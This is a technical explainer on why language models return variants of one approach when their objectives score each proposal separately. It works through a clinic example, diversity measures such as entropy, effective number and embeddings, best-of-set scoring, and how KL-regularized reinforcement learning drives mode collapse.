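# Why AI systems return variants of one approach when the objective does not score diversity

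## What is asked for, what is scored, and how diversity is counted

People use large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to come up with options like product ideas, research plans or ways around a practical problem. The models can write any number of answers to one request, but the answers tend to resemble each other. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models requests that have many good answers, ten times each. GPT-4o and the Claude 3 models gave fewer than three meaningfully different answers per request on average. Those models date from 2024, but newer ones still give similar answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 50 times each, and a river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 replies.

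One explanation is that developers and users steer AI systems with scores that often rate one answer at a time. If such a score does not rise when an answer differs from the others, it does not favor five different ideas over five versions of the same idea.

Suppose a clinic manager asks an AI system for five different ways to reduce missed appointments. The system proposes a text message the day before, an email three days before, an automated phone call, a message in the patient's first language, and a message with a link for cancelling. All five are reminders, although the system could also have proposed free transport to the clinic or same-day booking, which leaves patients little time to forget. The clinic rates each plan only on the share of appointments it expects the plan to save.

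Each of the five plans is a *proposal*, one solution or plan that an AI system returns. An *approach* is the idea that a group of proposals shares (some studies say "method family"). Reminding patients is one approach, and driving them to the clinic is another. A *variant* changes the details of an approach already proposed. For example, the email reminder is a variant if the text message is already on the list. The *objective* is the quantity that training, search or selection is meant to raise, which for the clinic is the share of appointments saved.

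### From the request to the score

The manager's request for "five different ways" affects the reply only to the extent that earlier training has made the model respond to such words. The clinic's number doesn't measure whether the five plans differ. It is an *item score*, which rates one proposal without regard to the others. A *set score* rates a group of proposals together. Averaging the item scores of five plans gives the group a score, but the average stays the same if the clinic swaps a transport plan for a fifth reminder with an equal score. To reward difference, a set score needs a term that compares the proposals with each other.

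Zhang and colleagues built a set score of this kind. They imagine a user who reads answers in order and who, after each one, asks for another with probability *p*, which they set at 0.8. An answer equivalent to an earlier one adds nothing. The score for *k* answers is

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · nᵢ · uᵢ

where uᵢ is the quality of answer *i*, and nᵢ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. Take five answers of equal quality. If all five differ, the set earns the full quality score; if the last four repeat the first, it earns about 30 percent of that. The average item score is the same in both cases. (A system trained on a set score may learn to game its test of difference, which is a separate difficulty.)

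A score can influence what the clinic receives by three routes:

- **Training.** In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The score then shapes the model before the manager types anything.
- **Search.** An agent, which is a model running in a loop with access to tools, can propose something, receive a score and revise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave a team of Claude agents a research problem and a server to which each agent could submit results, as often as it liked, and get a score back.
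- **Selection.** Someone generates a batch of proposals, scores them and keeps the winners. The model itself does not change, and it need not have seen the score.

One project can combine training, scoring during the work, and selection afterwards. Wen and colleagues ran agents that were already trained models and received scores while they worked. The researchers then took one of the top-performing methods to try at larger scale.

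The route matters because a model answering a single prompt does not optimize an evaluation metric it was never exposed to. If the manager types the request into a chat window and later calculates the savings in a spreadsheet, those figures cannot have caused the five reminders. If scoring caused them, it must have been the scoring the developer used in training. The spreadsheet can affect the result once the manager uses it to pick a plan, or pastes the figures back into the chat and asks for something better.

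Published benchmarks affect models only indirectly, when somebody trains, tunes or chooses a model with the results in mind. Zhang and colleagues looked at 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that over 90 percent evaluate a model on a single answer or its best one. They argue that this leads developers to improve the most likely answer and neglect the spread of possible answers. This is a plausible claim about developers' incentives.

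### Counting approaches

The simplest measure of diversity is the number of approaches in a set. It ignores how the proposals are spread over them. A hundred proposals with 99 reminders and one transport plan contain two approaches, and so do a hundred proposals split down the middle. *Shannon entropy* takes the spread into account. If pᵢ is the share of proposals that use approach *i*, the entropy in bits is

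H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The system returned five reminders for the clinic and nothing for transport or same-day booking, so the only share above zero is 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0 bits. If the system had instead returned two reminders, two transport schemes and one booking scheme, the shares would be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Each 0.4 share would contribute 0.4 × 1.32 = 0.53 bits and the 0.2 share would contribute 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.46 bits, for a total of about 1.52 bits.

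Bits are awkward to compare because doubling the number of equally common approaches adds only one bit. Eight give 3 bits and sixteen give 4. The *effective number of approaches*, which is 2 raised to the power of the entropy, is easier to compare. It is the number of equally common approaches that would give the same entropy, so it is 1 for the 5-0-0 split and about 2.9 for 2-2-1. Ecologists use the same quantity for species. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* uses natural logarithms and writes it as the exponential of the entropy. The paper also notes that pooling two collections with the same distribution and no shared types doubles the effective number, which makes it behave like a count.

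Schaeffer and colleagues warn that an effective number near two can come from two approaches of similar size or from one dominant approach with a long tail of rare ones. A hundred clinic proposals split evenly between reminders and transport have an effective number of 2, while eighty-seven reminders plus thirteen ideas that each occur once have one of about 2.05. A manager who read five proposals at random would usually see both approaches in the first pool and mostly reminders in the second, so the share of the most common approach should be reported with the effective number. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own data, the 617 replies that committed to a single metaphor for time had an effective number of 1.86, and 85.1 percent of them used the river. That is one dominant idea with a thin tail, whereas an earlier paper by Jiang and colleagues had described two main clusters.

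The size of the set also limits the entropy. Five proposals can reach at most 2.32 bits, when no two share an approach. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each idea from their agents into one of eleven method families, such as self-training or data filtering, and computed the entropy over those families at each step. Eleven equally common families would give 3.46 bits, but nine agents pursuing one idea each can reach at most 3.17. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead uses normalized entropy, which divides the entropy by its maximum, to compare AI proposals with 11,683 human research ideas. It labels every idea both by the kind of opportunity it takes up and by the kind of method it uses, and a set can be narrow on one labelling and broad on the other.

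All these figures therefore depend on someone's list of approaches. If the clinic lists "text reminder" and "phone reminder" as separate approaches, its 5-0-0 set looks diverse. The formula also treats any two approaches as equally different, so taxi vouchers and a shuttle bus, if listed separately, add as much diversity as taxi vouchers and same-day booking.

### Wording and substance

Asking what the reader would gain from the second of two proposals helps to decide whether they share an approach. Zhang and colleagues call two answers functionally different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with the same plot and new character names fails that test. Similarly, *MemBubble* (2026), a later benchmark, instructs its AI judge to treat two answers as equivalent if they give the same core answer in other words, in another order or with more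 detail. The judge must decide this relative to the question. For the question "how can we reduce missed appointments?", the text message and the email are the same core answer. If the manager had asked which channel to use for reminders, they would be different answers.

People apply this rule more easily than software does. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79 percent of the other 100. Counts of "distinct answers" that rely on such a classifier include its errors.

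A method that takes less work is to compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with related content get similar lists. But texts on the same topic can get similar lists even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to unrelated prompts have a median similarity of about 0.11, on a scale where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. Answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Jiang and colleagues had taken 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and between 20 and 32 percent of the different-idea pairs exceeded it. By this measure, a reminder plan and a transport plan could pass for near-duplicates because both discuss patients, clinics and missed appointments. The data still showed some real concentration, since the same-prompt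 pairs of Jiang and colleagues exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs.

Embeddings can also overstate diversity. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the prompt to ask for startling, poetic imagery, a measure of how many independent directions the embeddings spread over rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas, counted from labels, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not a statistically significant change. The labels are imperfect too, because under the strongest rewordings the labelling model could not assign 39 to 45 percent of the replies to any one idea.

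Differences in writing style do not fully explain the shortfall in diversity, however. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) examined GPT-4's product ideas for students, which clustered around things like water bottles, study aids and dorm organizers. The shortfall persisted after the researchers standardized the writing style.

*Novelty* is the distance between a proposal and earlier published work. It can be measured for a single proposal, whereas diversity exists only within a set. Five reminder systems of a kind no clinic has tried would be novel but would still share one approach. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) reports that high novelty does not imply diversity. It also describes the Vendi score, an effective number computed directly from the similarities between ideas. Three nearly identical ideas score about 1, and three wholly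 dissimilar ones score 3. The method doesn't require labelling ideas by approach, but it relies on the similarity measure.

### Which differences a task calls for

The kind of diversity that is useful depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into eight categories and specifies which differences between responses count in each.

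| Kind of task | Example | Difference that counts |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | Another random outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | Another solution strategy |
| Practical problem or design with many partly checkable solutions | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Another solution strategy |
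| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Other creative elements, such as plot or genre |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | Another view |

The clinic's request is a practical problem with many solutions that can be partly checked, so the manager should look for different strategies. Writing one reminder in five tones of voice would provide useful variety if the task were to write the reminder.

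To test the categories, Jain and colleagues had 22 people judge 105 pairs of answers. Half judged whether the answers differed in a meaningful way, and half applied the definition for the task. The majority verdicts of the two groups correlated at 0.90, which suggests that the categories describe distinctions people already draw. AI judges given the categories also correlated with the human verdicts at 0.90 or above overall. On practical and design problems, the AI judges reached 0.83 or more, compared with 0.66 for the embedding measure and 0.46 for a count of differing vocabulary. The study was small, with 15 pairs for each kind of task, and it left out mathematics because the annotators lacked the training.

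The categories also had practical effects. On questions with one correct answer, higher randomness settings and general requests for diversity produced about two different answers on average, at least one of which must be wrong. On mathematics problems, a general request for different answers did not produce different solution strategies, while a prompt that asked for another strategy by name yielded two or three among five replies. Some of that advantage is built in, because the prompts and the AI judges' instructions used the same definitions.

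*Diversity collapse* is the concentration of proposals on one or a few approaches when other workable ones exist. Entropy measures only the concentration. If transport and same-day booking could not work at this clinic, five reminder proposals would still give 0 bits, but this would not be diversity collapse. Many authors use the term "mode collapse", which *Generative AI mode collapse* describes as a loss of variety after training on human preferences, visible only across many outputs. Model collapse, by contrast, is the degradation of models trained on AI-generated data.

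For open-ended requests, it is harder to say how much concentration is too much. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that models that keep returning to it may have collapsed or may just match how people write. A comparison with human answers would help to decide, but when they ran a small pilot with paid online participants, they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions and did not use the pilot as a baseline.

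## Why scoring each proposal by itself favours variants of one approach

Suppose the clinic can shortlist two plans. It expects a text-message reminder and an email reminder each to save 70 percent of the appointments that patients would otherwise miss, and free transport to save 65 percent. The item scores are therefore 0.70, 0.70 and 0.65.

### Adding up the item scores

If the clinic judges a shortlist by the sum of its item scores, two reminders total 1.40, while a reminder and a transport plan total 1.35. Replacing a transport plan with a reminder raises the total by 0.05 whatever else is on the list, so the five-item list with the highest total is five reminders. This is true however small the gap between the two scores, so it would still be true if a transport plan scored 0.699 and a reminder 0.70.

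The same thing happens in recommender systems. In *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) discuss an example from the Netflix researcher Harald Steck, in which a viewer wants a romance 70 percent of the time and an action film 30 percent of the time. If the system knows nothing more about the individual films, every romance has a higher expected value than every action film, so the ten films with the highest total value are all romances.

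This result depends on the later reminders scoring about as well as the first. If the second-best reminder scored only 0.62, transport, at 0.65, would take second place, and the list would contain two approaches even though the objective does not score diversity. Peng and colleagues also study a case in which each further item of a type is less likely to succeed than the one before. In that case, the set with the highest total includes several types, though it still favors the most popular one. Scores for variants of a plan are unlikely to fall in this way, because a scorer that judges mainly by the underlying idea will give the variants nearly the same score.

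The sum also ignores how the plans overlap. A clinic cannot save 140 percent of its appointments, and a patient who has already read the text message gains little from the email. Search engines have long faced this problem. The *Introductory review to quantum information retrieval* (2020) points out that ranking pages by each one's own chance of being relevant is best only if the usefulness of one page does not depend on the others. *Ranking with Diverse Intents and Correlated Contents* (2013) gives an example with nine similar pages that each have a 2/3 chance of suiting the next user and a tenth, different page with a 1/3 chance. Sorting by those chances puts the tenth page last. In second place, it could help users whom the first page had failed, while another near-copy of the first page would help almost none of them. *Diversification as Risk Minimization* (2025) adds that sorting by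 relevance can completely leave out what a minority of users wanted.

### When only the better plan counts

If only the rule changes, so that the clinic tries both plans on its shortlist and keeps the one that saves more appointments, the shortlist is worth as much as its better plan.

This example assumes that each plan's actual result follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around its expected score, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The result therefore falls within 0.1 of the forecast about two times in three. The results of the two reminder plans have a correlation of 0.9, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly together. Both plans depend on whether patients miss appointments because they forget, so if one disappoints, the other probably will too. The transport plan's result is unrelated to theirs.

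The expected value of the better plan has an exact formula, which *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* (2009) credits to work by Clark from 1961. In the notation of *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (2026), which applies it to uncertain terrain maps, the formula for plans A and B is

E[max(A, B)] = μ_A Φ(α) + μ_B Φ(−α) + a φ(α), with α = (μ_A − μ_B) / a

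Here μ_A and μ_B are the plans' expected scores, σ_A and σ_B are their standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between their results. The standard deviation of the difference between the two results is *a* = √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B). The function φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point, so Φ(α) is the probability that plan A turns out better.

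For two reminders:

- a = √(0.01 + 0.01 − 0.018) = √0.002 = 0.0447
- α = 0, so each plan has an even chance of being the better one, and φ(0) = 0.3989
- expected best = 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.0447 × 0.3989 = 0.718

For one reminder and one transport plan:

- a = √(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.1414
- α = 0.05 / 0.1414 = 0.354, which gives Φ(α) = 0.638 and φ(α) = 0.375
- expected best = 0.70 × 0.638 + 0.65 × 0.362 + 0.1414 × 0.375 = 0.735

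The mixed pair has the lower sum but the higher expected best. Transport has the lower forecast, but it has a 36 percent chance of beating the reminder, often by a wide margin. A second reminder has a 50 percent chance of beating the first, but usually by very little.

Mixing stops paying when transport looks too weak, as the same formula shows for other forecasts:

| Shortlist | Sum of item scores | Expected score of the better plan |
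|---|---|---|
| Two reminders | 1.40 | 0.718 |
| Reminder and transport at 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.756 |
| Reminder and transport at 0.65 | 1.35 | 0.735 |
| Reminder and transport at 0.60 | 1.30 | 0.720 |
| Reminder and transport at 0.55 | 1.25 | 0.710 |
| Reminder and transport at 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.705 |

Transport breaks even at an expected score of about 0.59. Below that, the clinic does better with a second reminder, even though it will keep only one plan.

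The advantage of mixing also depends on the other two assumptions, which are how closely the results of the two reminder plans are correlated and how uncertain each plan's result is. If the reminder plans' results were unrelated, their expected best would be 0.756, well above the mixed pair. With transport at 0.65, mixing is better only if the correlation between the reminders exceeds about 0.62. If the standard deviation of every plan were below about 0.046, transport's disadvantage of 0.05 would outweigh the chance that it does better than the reminder plan, and two reminders would again be the better pair.

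Diversity can therefore be worth having without being scored, if the best of the set counts and the scores are uncertain. The rule "take the better plan" doesn't measure how different the plans are, but unlike a sum, it compares their results. Training on pass@k, which credits a group of attempts if at least one succeeds, uses a similar rule. But the clinic benefits from diversity only if it finds out how both plans perform before it chooses. If it picks the plan with the higher forecast, it will always pick the reminder, and its expected result is 0.70.

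Peng and colleagues work out the equivalent for longer lists. They assume that the viewer will watch only the best film on the list, and that the values of films in the genre the viewer wants follow an exponential distribution, in which higher values are rarer. The first romance on the list then adds 0.7 times the average value of a film in the right genre, the second adds half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. On a list of ten, the seventh romance adds 0.7/7 = 0.1 and the third action film adds 0.3/3 = 0.1. An eighth romance would add less than the third action film, so the best list has seven romances and three action films. When every film on the list counted, the best list for the same viewer had ten romances.

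The diversity this rule produces depends on how good an exceptional item can be. If film values are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, a few romances are enough to get close to the maximum, and a long list ends up only about 60 percent romance. If the distribution has a heavy tail, so that a rare film is worth many times a typical one, it remains worthwhile to keep drawing from the likelier genre. With a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed one, romance makes up about 84 percent of a long list at an exponent of 2 and about 99 percent at 1.2. Similarly, a clinic that believed one reminder in a thousand was far more effective than the rest would have a reason to try many reminders.

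In another version of the model, each type of item has its own fixed chance of success. Long lists then give more places to the types that fail more often, because finding one of those that works takes more tries. Peng and colleagues call the model deliberately stylized. They do not conclude that uniform lists are desirable when people use every item, since the model may leave out reasons for diversity.

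### Indifference and what breaks ties

The clinic's objective can be written as the average item score plus a weight *w* times the diversity of the set. Scoring each proposal by itself means setting w = 0. A negative weight would penalise diversity, so the clinic would accept a worse plan to make the set more uniform, which it would never do with w = 0. If new data raised the forecast for transport to 0.72, the objective with w = 0 would fill the list with transport plans, and if same-day booking also reached 0.72, any mixture of the two would score equally well.

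When several lists score the same or nearly the same, the choice between them depends on something other than diversity, which may be a small difference in score. Suppose reminders and transport are equally valuable, but the person or model scoring them rates reminders 0.01 higher because they are more familiar. A system that maximizes the sum of the scores will then return a list made up entirely of reminders.

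A model's prior habits, such as language models' repeated choice of a river as a metaphor for time, can also determine which approach dominates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealized optimizer that multiplies each option's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its score. If it starts with nine reminders for every transport plan and the two score the same, the ratio stays at nine to one however hard it optimizes. Another optimizer that meets the paper's definition moves all the probability at once to a single top-scoring option, so even a tie can end with one approach.

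A variant can also take less work to produce than a new approach. Turning a text-message plan into an email plan means changing a few words, while a transport plan needs vehicles, routes, a budget and a rule about who may ride. If a system has limited time and a new variant scores as well as a new approach, editing the existing plan is the faster way to produce the next proposal.

### How far the omitted-variable argument carries over

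There is a more general argument in AI safety about objectives that omit things people care about. *OptArgus* (2026) gives an example from workforce planning. If a planning model's objective includes wages but not the cost of firing people, layoffs count as free, and the resulting plan may involve repeatedly firing and rehiring the same workers to adjust capacity. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If diversity is one of those variables, a set of five reminders puts it at its lowest extreme.

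The word "often" matters in this claim. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that the claim is not immediately obvious. According to the essay, it is likely to hold when a system pushes the scored variables to unusual values, and less likely when the system only has to reach ordinary ones. A factory that has to make 15 widgets, for example, can use ordinary methods and leave everything else alone. For the clinic, a rule such as "any plan that saves at least 60 percent is good enough" would give reminders and transport the same score, so the score would no longer favour reminders and the choice would depend on the model's habits.

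The essay adds that scoring proposals against a target can favor familiar approaches because they are predictable. If the score falls with the squared distance from the target, a proposal's expected score is lower when its average result is further from the target and when its results vary more. Suppose the clinic aims for exactly 0.70. A well-tested reminder with an average of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.03 has an expected penalty of 0.0013. An untried transport plan with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected penalty of 0.01. Uncertainty therefore counts against transport here, whereas it counted in its favor under the best-of-two rule.

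Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that, under certain conditions, leaving something out of an objective must do harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes draw on a shared resource, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. A machine maximizes an objective that covers only some of them. If it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resource to raise one that the objective covers, and get a higher score, so it would not have settled.

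Their worked example is a recommender system that affects ad revenue, the quality of engagement, content diversity and community well-being. Because the user's attention is limited, the squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose all four start at 5, for a total of 20, and none can fall below 0. If the objective covers only revenue and engagement, the system raises those two to about 7.07 each and lowers diversity and well-being to 0. The objective rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total falls from 20 to 14.1.

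Whether the model fits a list of proposals depends on whether diversity uses up something that could otherwise raise the score. Places on the list are a shared resource, because a transport plan takes one that a reminder could have filled. If the transport plan scores 0.65 and every further reminder scores 0.70, replacing the plan with a reminder raises the total score, and the proof applies. If the scores are equal, the replacement gains nothing, so the proof gives no reason to expect diversity to fall. If the next reminder scores less than the transport plan, the objective itself favors a mixed list.

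Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly describe an "efficient" machine, which sacrifices an omitted attribute only when this raises its score. In their example, such a system may cut content diversity only if this increases revenue. This is the indifference described above. It protects diversity only if there was some at the start, and a language model with a strong habit may begin with five reminders.

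Their strongest theorem applies less well to diversity. Under that theorem, optimizing an incomplete objective eventually lowers the person's utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough and that extreme trade-offs are either impossible or undesirable. Diversity can fall only so far, because a set cannot contain fewer than one approach. In the two-plan example, the loss from a uniform list is 0.735 − 0.718 = 0.017, or fewer than two appointments in a hundred. The loss could be much larger if reminders failed completely, but it could not exceed what the missing approach would have achieved.

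Adding diversity to the objective does not guarantee a good result either. Cross and colleagues report Neth's criticism that the theorem considers only objectives that leave attributes out entirely, and they show that an objective sensitive to every attribute can still go badly wrong under some conditions. For example, a diversity term based on a poor list of approaches could still reward five reminders.

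### When one approach is known to be best

People often do not want more diversity, contrary to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumption that a person always wants more of every attribute. Suppose several large trials at similar clinics have shown that reminders prevent about 70 percent of missed appointments and transport about 30 percent. If the standard deviation is still 0.1, a transport plan has roughly a 0.2 percent chance of beating the reminder, and adding it to the list raises the expected best by only 0.0001, compared with 0.018 for a second reminder. The manager who asked for "five different ways" would get more out of five versions of the reminder that differ in timing or wording.

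In that case, the wording of the request conflicts with its purpose. A system that follows the request literally has to include four plans it has good reason to think are worse, and unless it labels them as worse, the manager may take all five for serious options. The risk is greater on factual questions. Jain and colleagues warn that a model that varies its answers to encyclopedia-style questions to seem less repetitive could misrepresent historical events.

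But a high item score is weak evidence that an approach is known to be best. Reminders also had the highest forecast in the original example, where transport still had a 36 percent chance of being the better approach. To tell the two cases apart, the manager needs to know how uncertain the forecasts are and whether the proposals would fail for the same reason. An average can also hide differences between patients. If most patients miss appointments because they forget, but some because they can't get to the clinic, reminders can be the best single plan and still do nothing for the patients who need transport.

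## What training on such a score does to a model

A language model gives each possible reply a probability, and each request draws one reply at random according to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning shifts probability towards replies with high item scores, and engineers call such a score the *reward*. In the examples below, each reply is one plan for the clinic, so the manager asks five times to get five plans.

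If developers trained on the reward alone, the model could drift into text that scores well but no longer reads like normal language. They therefore often add a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the *reference model*, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability of reply *y* under the model in training, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, and R(y) is its reward. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The weight β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that divergence.

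### Where training would end

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what a model would look like if training solved this problem perfectly. Rearranging the objective gives the answer. Dividing by β and combining the logarithms yields

J(π) / β = −Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β))]

The terms π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) are positive, but they do not add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

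π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective then reads

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training cannot change Z, which depends only on the reference model, the rewards and β. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. A perfectly trained model therefore gives each reply its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

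Because Z is the same for every reply, it cancels when one reply is compared with another:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β)

The formula also holds for whole approaches if all variants of an approach earn the same reward.

Suppose the reference model proposes only two plans, equally often: a reminder plan with a reward of 0.70 and a transport plan with a reward of 0.65. At β = 0.1, the trained model returns reminders exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times as often as transport, which is 62 percent of the time against 38 percent. At β = 0.01, the ratio is exp(5), or about 148, and transport falls to 0.7 percent. The effective number of approaches drops from 1.94 to 1.04, although the rewards have not changed. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the ratio is about 5 × 10²¹. The clinic's forecasts are uncertain by about 0.1, so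 a gap of 0.05 does not justify favoring reminders so heavily.

Now suppose both plans earn 0.70, but the reference model proposes reminders with probability 0.60 and transport with probability 0.02. The exponential factor is exp(0) = 1, so the starting ratio does not change, as with the idealized optimizer of Cross and colleagues, and reminders stay 30 times as likely as transport for every β. If the other 38 percent of replies earn less, lowering β only removes those replies, so reminders approach 0.60/0.62, or 97 percent, and transport approaches 3 percent. The chance of seeing transport at least once in five requests then rises from 10 to 15 percent. Equal rewards are common in training on mathematics, where every correct answer usually earns 1 and every wrong one 0.

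If the rarer plan also scores higher, which plan the model favors after training depends on β. When transport scores 0.05 higher and reminders are 30 times as likely at the start, the two are equally probable at β = 0.05 / log 30 ≈ 0.0147. The ratio between them stays within three to one only if β is between about 0.011 and 0.022. GX-Chen and colleagues found this kind of switch in a small simulation with two good answers. They calculated that it would happen at β = 0.132, and the preference changed between 0.15 and 0.10. A developer who uses one β for all requests cannot expect it to fall in the right range for each of them.

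The KL penalty somewhat rewards variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states that minus the KL divergence equals the entropy of the model's replies plus a term that favors replies likely under the reference model. In the clinic's notation, the weight *w* on diversity is therefore not quite zero. But this entropy is measured over individual replies rather than approaches, so a new wording of the text message can raise it as much as a transport plan.

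### Reversing the penalty

A natural remedy is to penalize the *forward* KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), instead of the usual *reverse* KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref). Forward KL grows without limit as the trained model's probability of giving one of the reference model's replies approaches zero. Textbooks therefore describe forward KL as favoring models that cover all the peaks of a distribution, and reverse KL as favoring models that concentrate on one.

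GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from fitting a shape that is too simple. A single bell curve cannot match a target with two peaks, so the direction of the divergence determines whether it settles on one peak or stretches over both. A language model can represent many peaks and could match the target either way. What matters then is the target itself, and with a forward penalty it is

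π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two plans earn the same reward, their denominators are equal, and a starting ratio of 30 to 1 again stays at 30 to 1. If the rewards differ, the better plan has the smaller denominator. For the reminder at 0.70 and transport at 0.65, with equal starting probabilities, the two penalties give these results:

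| β | Reminder to transport, reverse KL | Reminder to transport, forward KL | Transport's share, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.62 | 38% |
| 0.01 | 148 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10²¹ | 100 | 1% |

In this example, forward KL concentrates the model much less at low β. It doesn't prevent concentration, though, and it doesn't help an approach that starts out rare and scores no higher than the common one.

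Other researchers still blame the reverse KL divergence. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning implicitly minimizes this divergence to a target, which makes the model concentrate on some of the target's high-probability regions and neglect others. *Beyond Mode Collapse* makes a similar diagnosis and proposes approximating forward KL minimization. Both papers concern the divergence between the model and the target, whereas the forward penalty above measures the divergence between the reference model and the trained one. GX-Chen and colleagues agree that ordinary training follows a reverse KL gradient, and they show that adding the forward penalty does not make training follow the gradient of a forward KL divergence to any fixed target. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the target is already narrow or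 training fails to cover a broad one, and both can happen in the same model.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that both do. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce the number 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Most runs earned nearly the full reward. Across many values of β, all but one run with the ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one number. This was usually 1, which the model was already more likely to produce before training. The formula for π* explains why 1 remained more likely, but it explains the disappearance of 2 only if 2 was already very rare. Any run that ended up producing only 2 cannot have reached the optimum, because the optimum never reverses which of two equally rewarded answers is more likely.

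### How learning gets there

The optimum describes only the end of perfect training. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path towards it, in a simplified model without a KL penalty. The model holds one adjustable number zᵢ, called a logit, for each outcome, and the *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities:

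pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zₖ)

The *advantage* aᵢ of an outcome is its reward minus the current average reward. Training moves each logit in proportion to its effect on the average reward, which works out as pᵢ · aᵢ. The factor pᵢ appears because the model collects an outcome's reward only as often as it produces that outcome. Since the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, the ratio changes at the rate

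d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ

Two outcomes with the same reward have the same advantage, but the more common one gets the larger push. Suppose the clinic counts any plan that works as 1 and any plan that fails as 0, and the model starts as follows:

| Plan | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Probability × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 0.60 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Transport | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
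| Plan that fails | 0.20 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.16 |

Both good plans gain on the bad one, but the reminder gains faster. The log-ratio of reminder to transport rises at a rate of 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08, although the two plans are equally good. Solving the equations for this example gives a ratio that starts at 3 to 1 and rises to about 10 to 1 when 99 percent of replies are good plans, and to about 31 to 1 at 99.9 percent. With a KL penalty, the optimum would keep the ratio at 3 to 1.

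The drift also slows, because the advantage of each good plan equals the remaining probability of the bad one, which shrinks as training succeeds. Raising the success rate from 99 to 99.9 percent takes about eight times as long as reaching 99 percent. The ratio has no upper limit in these equations, but a developer who stops at a reasonable success rate would still see some transport plans.

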